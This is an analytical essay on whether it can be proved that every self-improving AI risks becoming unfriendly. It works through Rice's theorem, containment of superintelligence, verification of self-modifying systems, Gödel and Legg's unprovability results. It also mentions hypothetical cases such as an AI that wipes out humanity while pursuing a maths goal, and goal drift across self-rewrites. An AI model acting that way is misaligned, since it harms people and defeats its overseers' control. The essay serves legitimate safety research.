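# Can it be proved that every self-improving AI risks becoming unfriendly?

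## The claim and what a proof of it would have to show

A self-improving AI is a system that changes its own program, or builds a successor to replace it, to perform better. Human designers write only the first version and each version produces the next, so later versions may not still serve the people who started the process. An AI is friendly if it acts in line with human interests over its whole run, and unfriendly if it does not.

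One pessimistic claim is that every self-improving AI, however it is written, has at least some fixed, non-trivial probability of becoming unfriendly. Only a mathematical proof could establish this, because the claim also covers programs that nobody has written yet, which experiments cannot test.

Programming errors in a self-improving AI are hard to detect if they do not hurt its performance. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, compares them to mutations that can pass from one generation of the software to the next and build on one another, until the system malfunctions or misjudges the quality of its own next version. He adds that a proof of safety applies only to one version of the source code, so each rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspects that re-proving slightly altered code is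 easier than starting afresh. These points make the claim plausible, but they leave open how large the risk is and whether careful design could shrink it to almost nothing.

### Where the question comes from

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, introduced the term "Friendly AI" for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He set no upper limit on how advanced these systems could be, so he ruled out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which might work for a while but would fail in the long term. Before discussing trade-offs, he described an ideal Friendly AI that "creates zero risk". The universal claim is that no one can reach this ideal or even come arbitrarily close to it.

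Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like competence), was an early doubter that AI could be proved friendly. The title of his 2006 paper, which begins "Apparent limitations on the 'AI friendliness'", names the complexity of the world as the obstacle. In the same year, Shane Legg attempted a formal proof that a powerful AI cannot be proved friendly. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, list three obstacles to a proof of friendliness. It would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal definition of friendliness, though moral philosophers have failed for centuries to formalise human morality. If the proof depends on the physical surroundings, it would also need a formal model of those, though the world is complex and physics has no complete and consistent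 theory of it. They conclude that guaranteed friendly AI "is not achievable", though they say they would love to be wrong.

None of these obstacles establishes a minimum level of risk, and Goertzel and Pitt go on to propose ways of making friendliness much more likely. The last two obstacles also apply to a proof that every self-improving AI is dangerous, which would need a definition of "unfriendly" and a model of the world just as much as a proof of safety would.

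A further reason for doubt is Goertzel's view, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, that useful systems will need "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He may well be right, but unpredictable steps can still lead to a predictable result. For example, a spectator who cannot guess a single move of a strong chess program can still be confident that it will beat a beginner.

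### Programs, proofs and goals

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. Because programs are text, a program can read and rewrite other programs or itself. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that finishes with an answer on every input it is meant for. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable.

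A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to check any proof line by line. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that a utility function can encode egoism as easily as an ethical theory. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each history of observations. Two programs with different code can follow the same policy.

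### The formula and its parts

With these terms the universal claim becomes:

for every program p in C: P(p's run becomes unfriendly) ≥ ε, with ε > 0

The run includes everything that p's successors do. The number ε (epsilon) is the same for all programs, so the claim is much stronger than saying that no AI is perfectly safe. Suppose engineers had an endless series of designs with risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every design would carry some risk, but the claim would be false, because for any positive ε, some design in the series would have a risk below it.

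C is the class of programs the claim covers. Yampolskiy classifies self-changing software by how deeply it changes itself. Some programs, such as computer viruses that evade detection, rewrite their code only to disguise it. Others tune themselves to a task but keep much the same underlying algorithm. A recursively self-improving system may replace its whole algorithm several times, and it gets better at making improvements. For a claim about AI risk to be of interest, C has to include this last kind.

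Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursively self-improving system must be able to alter all of its code, or whether some parts, such as the encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, must stay fixed. "However written" appears to cover systems with protected parts, so C should include them. If a theorem covered only systems that can rewrite all their code, designers could avoid its conclusion by protecting some of the code.

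"Unfriendly" is the least exact term in the claim. Yudkowsky meant outward behaviour that a human would roughly call unfriendly, and he recognised that killing a human does not necessarily qualify, because a doctor may give a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it with informed consent. His short summary of friendliness included an end to "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he said that it would make sense to fellow humans but not to a machine. A proof needs a more precise definition, so each theorem in this area replaces friendliness with a narrower formal property, such as a program never executing a forbidden instruction or never changing its utility function.

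The second of these properties is goal stability, which is easy to confuse with friendliness. Goertzel (2010), in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, calls a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and he treats this as a separate problem from giving it good goals. In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computing equipment and wipes out humanity in the process. This AI is unfriendly even though it shows no value drift (a change, over successive modifications, in the goals that a system in fact pursues). Conversely, a system that began with a bad goal could drift into a good one. Goertzel suspects that preserving a formally defined goal is the easier problem, at least if the design restricts self-modification somewhat. He thinks the hard problem is updating the goal's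 content as the world changes while keeping to its spirit.

Goertzel also separates what happens inside the computer from what happens outside it. Yudkowsky had explained to him that the hoped-for proofs concern only the "highly deterministic environment of a CPU". They would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs, and that it preserves this property as it modifies itself. Goertzel calls such a system internally friendly, but it may not be physically friendly. In his extreme example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000, so an AI that passed this threshold would bring about the end of humanity even if its goals were flawless. The meaning of the claim that every self-improving AI risks becoming unfriendly depends on whether such a case counts as unfriendly.

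That leaves the probability. A deterministic program in a completely specified world does one thing only, so its chance of becoming unfriendly is 0 or 1. To get anything in between, one has to spread probability over many possible worlds w:

P(p's run becomes unfriendly) = the sum, over all w, of P(w) × u(p, w)

where u(p, w) is 1 if p becomes unfriendly in w and 0 if it does not. If the program tosses coins, the results of the tosses belong to w as well. The worlds may differ in the environment, meaning the people, data and events that the system meets. They may differ in hardware faults. Or the spread may stand for our own ignorance, in the way that someone who has not computed the trillionth digit of π may call it 50 per cent likely to be even, although there is nothing random about it.

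On the ignorance reading, the claim is about what anyone can know, and a proof that p is friendly would lower the probability, but not to zero. Sotala and Yampolskiy recall that cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, but attackers later broke the implementations. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not match how the protocols worked in practice.

### Two ways to make the claim trivial

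The claim is trivially false if C is wide enough to include programs that only become more efficient. In this form of improvement, which Yampolskiy describes, the new version solves the same problems with less time or memory and is otherwise equivalent to the old one. His example is a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain.

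A self-improving program could accept a new version only if there is a proof that it gives the same output as the old version on every input. Every later version would then behave like the first. If the first version is friendly in every world under consideration, and greater speed alone does no harm, the probability of an unfriendly run is exactly 0. Such a program refutes the claim for any C that includes it.

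Hardware faults also make the claim true, for equally uninteresting reasons. Every physical memory has faults, and error correction makes them rarer without eliminating them. Suppose that all the programs in C run on machines with M bits of memory, that each bit independently flips with a small probability q in a given second, and that at least one unfriendly program fits into the memory. Then the chance that faults alone write that program into the machine during that second is at least q^M. This bound is an ε that holds for every program in C. For one gigabyte of memory and a q of one in a thousand trillion, it is 10 to the power of minus 120 billion, which is too small to affect any decision. It also has nothing to do with self-improvement, since the same bound applies to a spreadsheet running on the same machine.

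The value of a proof therefore depends on the choice of C and the size of ε. C would have to include powerful, open-ended systems acting in the physical world, even those whose designers took every precaution. Defining C as "systems whose goals change unpredictably" would assume most of what the proof is meant to show. The proof would also have to derive an ε large enough to matter, say one in a thousand, from something inherent in self-improvement. Because the claim covers every program in C, a single program with a risk below ε would refute it.

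### Three weaker statements

Arguments for the universal claim often establish one of the following instead:

- No algorithm sorts all programs correctly into friendly and unfriendly.
- Whatever formal proof system one chooses, some friendly programs have no proof of their friendliness in it.
- Some programs drift in the worst case: there is at least one program, and one world, in which its goals change for the worse.

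All three can hold while the universal claim fails, as a small example shows. Suppose a controller runs the boiler in an apartment block on ideal hardware. Every night it replaces its code with a faster version that it has proved equivalent. It also carries a program, m, that is unrelated to heating, and runs one more step of m each night. If m ever halts, the next rewrite drops the rule that keeps the boiler's pressure below the danger level. The controller is safe in every other respect. Different choices of m give different controllers, and C contains all of them.

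A controller in C is unfriendly exactly when its m halts. An algorithm that correctly sorted these controllers into friendly and unfriendly would solve the halting problem, and Turing showed that no algorithm can.

For any proof system that never proves a falsehood, C contains controllers that will never harm anyone but that the system cannot prove friendly. If every friendly controller had such a proof, a machine could run any m while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either m would halt or the search would find a proof that the corresponding controller is friendly, and hence that m runs forever, so the machine would again solve the halting problem.

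Worst-case drift is the easiest to find: let m halt after ten steps, and the pressure rule soon disappears.

But C also contains the controller whose m does nothing except return to its start and repeat. This m never halts, so the pressure rule stays in place forever and the probability of an unfriendly run is 0, which is below every positive ε.

A program can drift in the worst case without a sizeable risk of drifting. For example, a controller that drops the rule only if a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row drifts in the worst case, but the chance of this is less than one in 10^30. The unprovability statement is even further from the universal claim, because it concerns programs that are assumed to be friendly.

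The boiler example depends on the freedom to pick m, and engineers have the same freedom when they choose what to build. Yampolskiy accepts this point for Rice's theorem, the general result behind the statement about sorting. He writes that the theorem rules out a test that works on arbitrarily chosen programs, but that programs people design with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

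## Rice's theorem: no algorithm can sort safe programs from unsafe ones

No algorithm can sort the boiler controllers into friendly and unfriendly ones. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem is the starting point for many arguments that nobody can guarantee safe AI.

### The theorem and its proof

A program takes an input and either returns an output or runs forever without returning one. Two programs compute the same function if they return the same outputs on the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs, however different their code is. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is:

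For any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, no algorithm correctly tells, for every program, whether the program has the property.

Rice's theorem can be applied to harm only if a program's output determines whether it does harm. Suppose a program controls an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The program takes the patient's record as input and returns a rate in millilitres per hour. Any rate above 10 harms the patient and no other rate does. If the program returns nothing, the pump stays shut, which we assume is also harmless. A pump program then "never harms a human" if it returns no rate above 10 for any patient.

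Suppose there were an algorithm S that could tell, for every pump program, whether it never harms a human. Take any program m and any input i. From them one can write a pump program H with two steps:

1. Run m on i and ignore whatever it returns.
2. Return the rate 50, whatever the patient's record contains.

Running m is harmless in itself, because only the final rate reaches the pump. If m halts on i, H moves on to step 2 and gives every patient an overdose. If m runs forever, H never reaches step 2 and the pump stays shut. So H never harms a human exactly when m never halts on i, and we could find out whether m halts on i by running S on H. Since this works for every m and i, S would solve the halting problem, so S cannot exist.

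The proof uses only two facts about harm: a program that never returns anything has the property "never harms a human", and a program that always returns 50 lacks it. For any other non-trivial property, only step 2 changes. It runs a program that has the property if the program that never returns anything lacks it, or one that lacks the property if that program has it.

Some choices of m make H very hard to judge. Suppose m checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. An inspector would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture to show that this H is safe.

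*Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, sets out the theorem's limits. The theorem concerns only the function a program computes, not how the program runs. It therefore doesn't rule out checking whether a program halts within five steps, which can be done by running it for five steps. The theorem also allows procedures that can confirm one of the two answers whenever it is true. For example, one can test a pump program by running it on all possible patients in parallel, a few steps at a time, until a rate above 10 appears. This eventually exposes every harmful program, but the search may never end for a harmless one. Checking what a program does within an hour is possible in principle, because a computer can take only finitely many steps and read only finitely much input in that time, but friendliness concerns the whole run.

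A verifier is sound if it never passes a harmful program, and complete if it never rejects a harmless one. By Rice's theorem, no verifier that always gives an answer can be both, but sound verifiers are easy to write. For example, a verifier could pass only those pump programs whose output goes through a fixed last line that caps the rate at 10. It would reject many harmless programs that lack this line, but never pass a harmful one.

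### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of argument to AI that far surpasses the most gifted humans. It describes such an AI as a program R that acts on the world and takes the state of the world, D, as its input. A function Harm(R, D) would tell whether running R on D harms humans. A second function, Control(R, D), would block R if running it would harm humans and let it run otherwise. The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm works the same way as H.

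Containment in this sense requires a verifier that is both sound and complete. A box that never lets any program act would prevent all harm, but it would not qualify because it also blocks harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues have a good reason for such a strict requirement, since an AI that can never act is useless.

They extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate any program on any input and that its language contains an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses this result to support the view that nobody can fully contain a superintelligent AI. That claim is much stronger, and the assumption about simulation does not justify it. An AI could run any program that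 users give it, for at most an hour in an isolated part of its memory, and then show them the result. H is dangerous because its second step makes a harmful act depend on whether m halts, and designers can leave that step out.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made a similar objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It said designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

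Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricting the class of programs. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted classes, and they mention its use in train scheduling. They think it will not help with superintelligence, because engineers will write such systems in languages that can express any algorithm and will give them the state of the world as input. But these languages can also express predictable programs, such as CSER's example, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Alfonseca and colleagues may be right that a system able to help with epidemics and climate change would be too complex to verify, but that is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from their theorem.

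Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difference with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a very simple program that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape among all halting programs with the same number n of internal states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n, but the researchers point out that this does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a given n. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

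Rice's theorem may not apply to traits such as being contained or moral. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) develops a separate formalism for the traits of machines and concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether such a trait is undecidable. Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, so it does not cover a safety property that depends on speed. Two pump programs may compute the same function, but patients will fare differently if one takes a second and the other takes a day. The direct construction with HaltHarm may still work in such a case, but it needs its own proof.

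### Does safety survive the next modification?

Up to this point, the program under inspection has stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance that a safe program will still be safe after it modifies itself. He numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and calls a program's number its index. One step of self-modification is then a rule Φ (phi) that turns the index x of the current program into the index Φ(x) of its successor. Φ must be computable and must give a result for every x. Applying it again and again produces the system's whole history:

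x₀, x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁), ...

P is the set of functions that count as safe, and a program is safe if the function it computes belongs to P. The theorem has three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function as each other.
- The silent program, which never returns anything, is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

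Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell for every x whether program x and its successor have the same status (both safe or both unsafe).

The proof reduces this to Rice's theorem. Let Q be the set of functions whose status stays the same under Φ. By the first condition, a program's function determines its successor's function, so belonging to Q is a property of functions, as Rice's theorem requires. The property is non-trivial because Q contains the silent function, which is unsafe both before and after Φ is applied, but excludes a safe function with an unsafe successor. Rice's theorem therefore applies. Gumbau Mezquita describes his result as Rice's theorem "one level up".

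The first condition is restrictive, because a self-improving system usually works on its code and may find a shortcut in a tidy program that it would miss in a tangled program with the same behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita introduces Φ as self-improvement in its most general form, but his theorem covers only modifications where such differences in code never affect the successor's behaviour.

One of his two conclusions is that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even given that the present version is safe. This does not follow. The theorem is about identifying programs whose status stays the same, including those that are unsafe in both versions, and an algorithm could fail at this merely because it cannot tell whether the present version is safe.

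This happens in Gumbau Mezquita's own illustration, where a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and each modification produces a program that returns no answer on any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can immediately tell that the next one will not be.

The conclusion is true for some other properties, however. Suppose each update of the pump program halves every rate up to 8 and doubles every rate above 8. "Safe" again means never returning a rate above 10, so a program that returns nothing is safe. For any m, take the pump program that runs m and, if m halts, returns the rate 9 for every patient. This program is safe whether or not m halts. Its successor runs m and returns 18 if m halts, so the successor is safe exactly when m never halts. No algorithm can decide that for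 every m, even though all the original programs are known to be safe.

### Are only narrow systems certifiable?

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing the function it computes. He calls such a system narrow rather than general, and infers that no system can be both general and certified safe.

The update rule for the pump provides a counterexample. Suppose the first program returns the rate 8 for every patient, and its successors return 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on. No two versions compute the same function, so the system never stops changing in the required sense. Yet we can easily prove that it stays safe forever, because the rule always lowers a rate of 8 or less. The counterexample holds even under the theorem's exact conditions, where failing to return a rate counts as unsafe, because every version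 returns a rate for every patient.

Rice's theorem shows that no method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't follow that no general system can be proved safe. For any one program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right verdict. Knowing which one is right requires a proof about that particular program. The next section uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to address whether a true statement might lack a proof.

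The pump with ever smaller doses is hardly a general intelligence, but a safe pump program could contain one. Suppose a pump program runs on ideal hardware and includes a planner, which can be any program at all and can rewrite itself any number of times. The planner can affect the outside world only by proposing a rate, and a fixed last line of the pump program, which the planner cannot alter, reduces any rate above 10 to 10. No version of the system ever gives an overdose, however intelligent the planner becomes.

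This is easy to prove because there is a simple test for an overdose. There is no such test for harm to humans in general, an obstacle Goertzel and Pitt had already listed. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not create this obstacle or show that it will last.

He does say that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. He also considers issuing a new certificate after each change, and objects that this comes too late, since the new version is already acting by then. But a system can look for a proof about its successor before installing it, and keep the old version if it finds none. Such a gate will turn down some good successors. (The section on automated checks takes up a self-referential proof about the limits of these gates.)

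His argument against supervision by other AIs has a similar gap. He argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true if the supervisor has to work out unaided whether an arbitrary system is safe. But if the supervised AI has to submit a proof with each modification, a short fixed program can check the proof line by line.

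### Designers choose what they build

Yudkowsky answers arguments from Rice's theorem with the example of computer chips that multiply. The theorem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly. Engineers can still make chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. To verify a large chip, engineers guide the construction of a formal proof, and a machine checks every step. Yudkowsky points out that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, whereas a human checking the longer proof would probably miss an error.

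*Design, Implement and Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument about software in general. It treats friendliness as a function that takes an AI and returns yes or no, and accepts that this function is undecidable. But if that ruled out friendly AI, it would also rule out all useful software. Programmers avoid the problem by developing a program together with an understanding of why it does what they want. CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

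I think this reply defeats the inference from Rice's theorem to the impossibility of safe AI, but it does not show that anyone will build a safe one. The reply helps in practice only if engineers choose designs they can verify, and today they mostly do not. They choose a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers inside a neural network, and nobody fully understands the result. In the discussion of *Design, Implement and Verify*, one participant thinks developers could be reasonably sure of an AI made by such brute-force methods if they chose the starting point and training criteria cleverly or had tools for looking inside it. Another thinks nobody can verify an "arbitrarily complex, opaque blob" after the fact. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a great potential source of risk.

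A self-improving system chooses its own later versions. Rice's theorem still allows it to choose as chip engineers do, installing only successors it has proved safe. Löb's theorem raises the separate problem of whether the system can prove this about successors that reason as powerfully as it does.

### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues describe how designers can build AI systems that provably have a desired property. Designers start with a finite stock of components that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, each with a proof. The desired property is that a "judge" function, which looks at an input and the system's output, approves the output every time. Melo and colleagues also require the system to halt,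 because otherwise the judge might never receive an output.

An ordinary feed-forward neural network meets this requirement. Each layer performs a fixed number of calculations, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If the inputs are L bits long, one could test all 2^L of them, but even 100 bits would require more than 10^30 tests. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. Every final output then passes the judge, whatever the network does, much as the pump's last line guarantees a safe rate. They say that defining the judge is the hard part.

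Putting such a network in a loop can remove the guarantee. An AI agent may call a language model endlessly, and even if a judge approves each output, the outputs' combined effect may be unsafe. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. Another option is a utility function whose penalty for running too long exceeds any reward the system could earn. They want checking to take roughly 2^80 steps, rather than the 2^1,000,000 that a one-megabit memory could require, and they want about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one. They state that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

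Even if every program halts on every input, no algorithm can always decide whether a program is safe if the number of inputs is unlimited. Consider a pump program that, for patient number n, runs m for n steps and returns the rate 50 if m has halted, or 5 otherwise. It halts for every patient, but it harms someone exactly when m halts, so no algorithm can correctly judge the safety of all programs of this kind. Safety becomes decidable for the systems that Melo and colleagues describe when the inputs have a fixed length or the whole system stops after a fixed number of steps, because then there are only finitely many cases to check.

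Gumbau Mezquita's answer to them relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is a parent of". A first-order sentence describes such objects with words like "and", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object", as in "everyone has a parent". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, provided the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects.

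The proof again starts from an arbitrary program m. One can write a sentence that describes a complete run of m, with objects standing for moments in time and cells of memory. Its relations record which symbol is in each cell at each moment, where the machine is reading and what internal state it is in. The sentence states that the run begins correctly, that each moment follows from the previous one by m's rules, and that m halts at some moment. A halting run needs only finitely many moments and cells, so the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when m halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when m never halts. An algorithm that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would solve the halting problem, because one could run m and watch the list for the negation, as with the search for proofs about the boiler controllers.

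Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration. He accepts that safety on any one configuration is decidable, but no algorithm can decide it across all of them, and a self-modifying system might end up on any of them. This limit matters for a system that can keep acquiring memory, as a self-improving AI well might. A system with a fixed memory and a limit on its total number of steps is unaffected, because all its successors have to fit within the same limits. Even when memory can grow, the theorem rules out only a general method, so proofs about particular programs remain possible. Programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every finite length, and the pump's last line caps the rate on a machine of any size.

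His point about computing time is stronger. Even on one fixed configuration, checking can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. He gives chess, with roughly 10^44 positions, as an example of a finite problem that nobody can solve by going through every case. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all problems, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that some PSPACE problems have no fast solution. Melo and colleagues also concede that their checks may be too slow to carry out. Designers who give up completeness can still have a sound and fast verifier, such as the one that looks for the pump's last line.

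### Undecidability and probability

The universal claim requires a minimum risk ε, and undecidability does not provide one. Rice's theorem contains no probabilities, so it gives no estimate of how common harmful programs are or how likely engineers are to build one.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is the rate at which a judge of many machines makes mistakes, not the probability that a particular AI becomes unfriendly. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe machine, since it rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. And if "arbitrarily small" did describe the risk from AI, the universal claim would be false, because it requires a fixed minimum risk.

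Two more kinds of pump show that undecidability is compatible with almost any level of risk. Both draw a random whole number from one to a million when they start. The cautious kind never opens unless it draws 1, in which case it runs m and gives an overdose if m halts. Its risk of giving an overdose is one in a million if m halts and zero if m doesn't. The reckless kind gives an overdose at once unless it draws 1, in which case it runs m and gives an overdose only if m halts. Its risk is 100% if m halts and 999,999 in a million if m doesn't. For both kinds, telling which of the two risks a pump has means deciding whether m halts, so no algorithm can do it for every pump.

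## Arguments that a powerful AI cannot be proved friendly

Rice's theorem does not settle whether a particular friendly program can be proved friendly. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that some true statements cannot be proved in a given formal system. Researchers have tried to derive a limit on friendly AI from it.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

When Gödel was born in 1906, mathematicians had just reduced most of their subject to a few axioms. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2006), in *Kurt Gödel's 100th Birthday*, recalls that it then seemed possible to prove or disprove anything in mathematics almost mechanically. Gödel showed that this hope fails even for whole numbers:

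For every consistent formal proof system that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's proof assigns a number to every formula and every proof, so that a statement about numbers can also describe what a system proves. For any consistent system F that can prove basic facts of arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic under this numbering. F would then have proved the negation of G as well, which would make it inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

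Anyone who accepts this argument can add G to F as a new axiom. The larger system proves G immediately, but it has an unprovable statement of its own. A statement is therefore unprovable only relative to a particular system.

The argument for G depends on F being consistent. A reasonably strong F can formalize this argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible. So no consistent, reasonably strong system can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

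Some of the friendly boiler controllers have no proof of friendliness, but engineers could choose a controller that has one. Showing that a powerful AI cannot be proved friendly therefore requires a reason why powerful systems in particular would lack proofs.

### Legg's sketch

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried to supply such a reason on his blog in September 2006. He published a post called "Friendly AI is bunk" and, six days later, the proof sketch "Unprovability of Friendly AI". A reader who discussed the sketch in 2016 took its argument to be roughly this:

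1. To prove that an AI is both powerful and friendly, one has to prove that it is powerful.
2. Beyond a certain level of power, Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof.
3. So nobody can prove that a very powerful AI is friendly.

The sketch turned out to be wrong. Goertzel and Pitt still cite both posts, but to show that friendliness is difficult to define formally. Legg later raised a practical objection. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be first. He also thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things.

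### Powerful predictors have no proof of their power

Legg (2006) proved a rigorous counterpart of step 2 of the sketch in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The paper concerns programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each symbol from the ones before it. Such a predictor learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Here, a predictor has power n if it learns to predict every sequence of complexity n or less.

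For any n, there is a predictor that eventually makes no mistakes on any endless sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. Suppose h of the programs of up to n bits generate endless sequences. At each stage, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then finds one that agrees with the data so far and copies its next symbol. Eventually only the h endless programs produce enough symbols, the data rule out all the wrong ones, and the mistakes stop. But someone has to give the predictor the right value of h, and no algorithm can calculate h for every n.

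A powerful predictor must also be complex. For any predictor p, one can generate a sequence that p always gets wrong by running p at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. If p always predicts 0, the result is 1111... If p predicts 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last symbol, the result is 1010... The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. But a predictor of power n learns every sequence of complexity up to n, so this sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least about n.

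This leads to the unprovability theorem. For any n beyond some threshold, a formal proof system that proves only true statements cannot prove of any predictor that it has power n, although such predictors exist. Suppose a program searches through all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor has power n, then prints that predictor. For n = 1,000,000, the program needs a fixed number of bits to describe the proof system and about 20 more to write down n. If it ever printed a predictor, this short program would be a description of that predictor. But a predictor of power 1,000,000 needs about a million bits, so the search never succeeds. The same contradiction arises for every sufficiently large n. Legg estimates that the threshold is "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of proof system and programming language.

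He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends the result to reinforcement learners, which learn to act so as to gain rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

But the theorem depends on a very demanding notion of power. A predictor of power n must learn to predict even sequences that no computer could generate in practice. Legg shows how much this matters in the same paper by describing one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all n beyond some point. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and copies one that fits the data. The proof that it learns all these sequences is only a few lines long. The predictor would be far too slow to use, but the unprovability theorem also ignores speed. Legg acknowledges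 that limiting only the sequences' computing time makes the problem trivial. He suggests limiting the predictors' computing time as well, which he expects to make the analysis much harder.

Legg's definition of power ignores speed, which has an odd consequence for self-improvement. Suppose a deterministic program rewrites itself a billion times without any outside data. Anyone with the first version could reconstruct the last by running it and stopping after a billion rewrites, so the last version's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the first's by only about 30 bits, plus a constant. By Legg's theorem, the last version's power can hardly exceed its complexity. Yet it might solve in a second what took the first version a century. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, questions whether rising Kolmogorov complexity has much to do with rising intelligence, since random noise has the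 highest complexity. Legg's theorem shows that complexity is necessary for power as he defines it, but his definition leaves out much of what makes an AI useful or dangerous.

### Assuming power and proving safety

The conclusion of the 2006 sketch does not follow even if nobody can prove that an AI is powerful. Proving that an AI is powerful and friendly requires proving that it is powerful, but proving "if this AI is powerful, then it is friendly" does not, because that proof can assume the AI is powerful.

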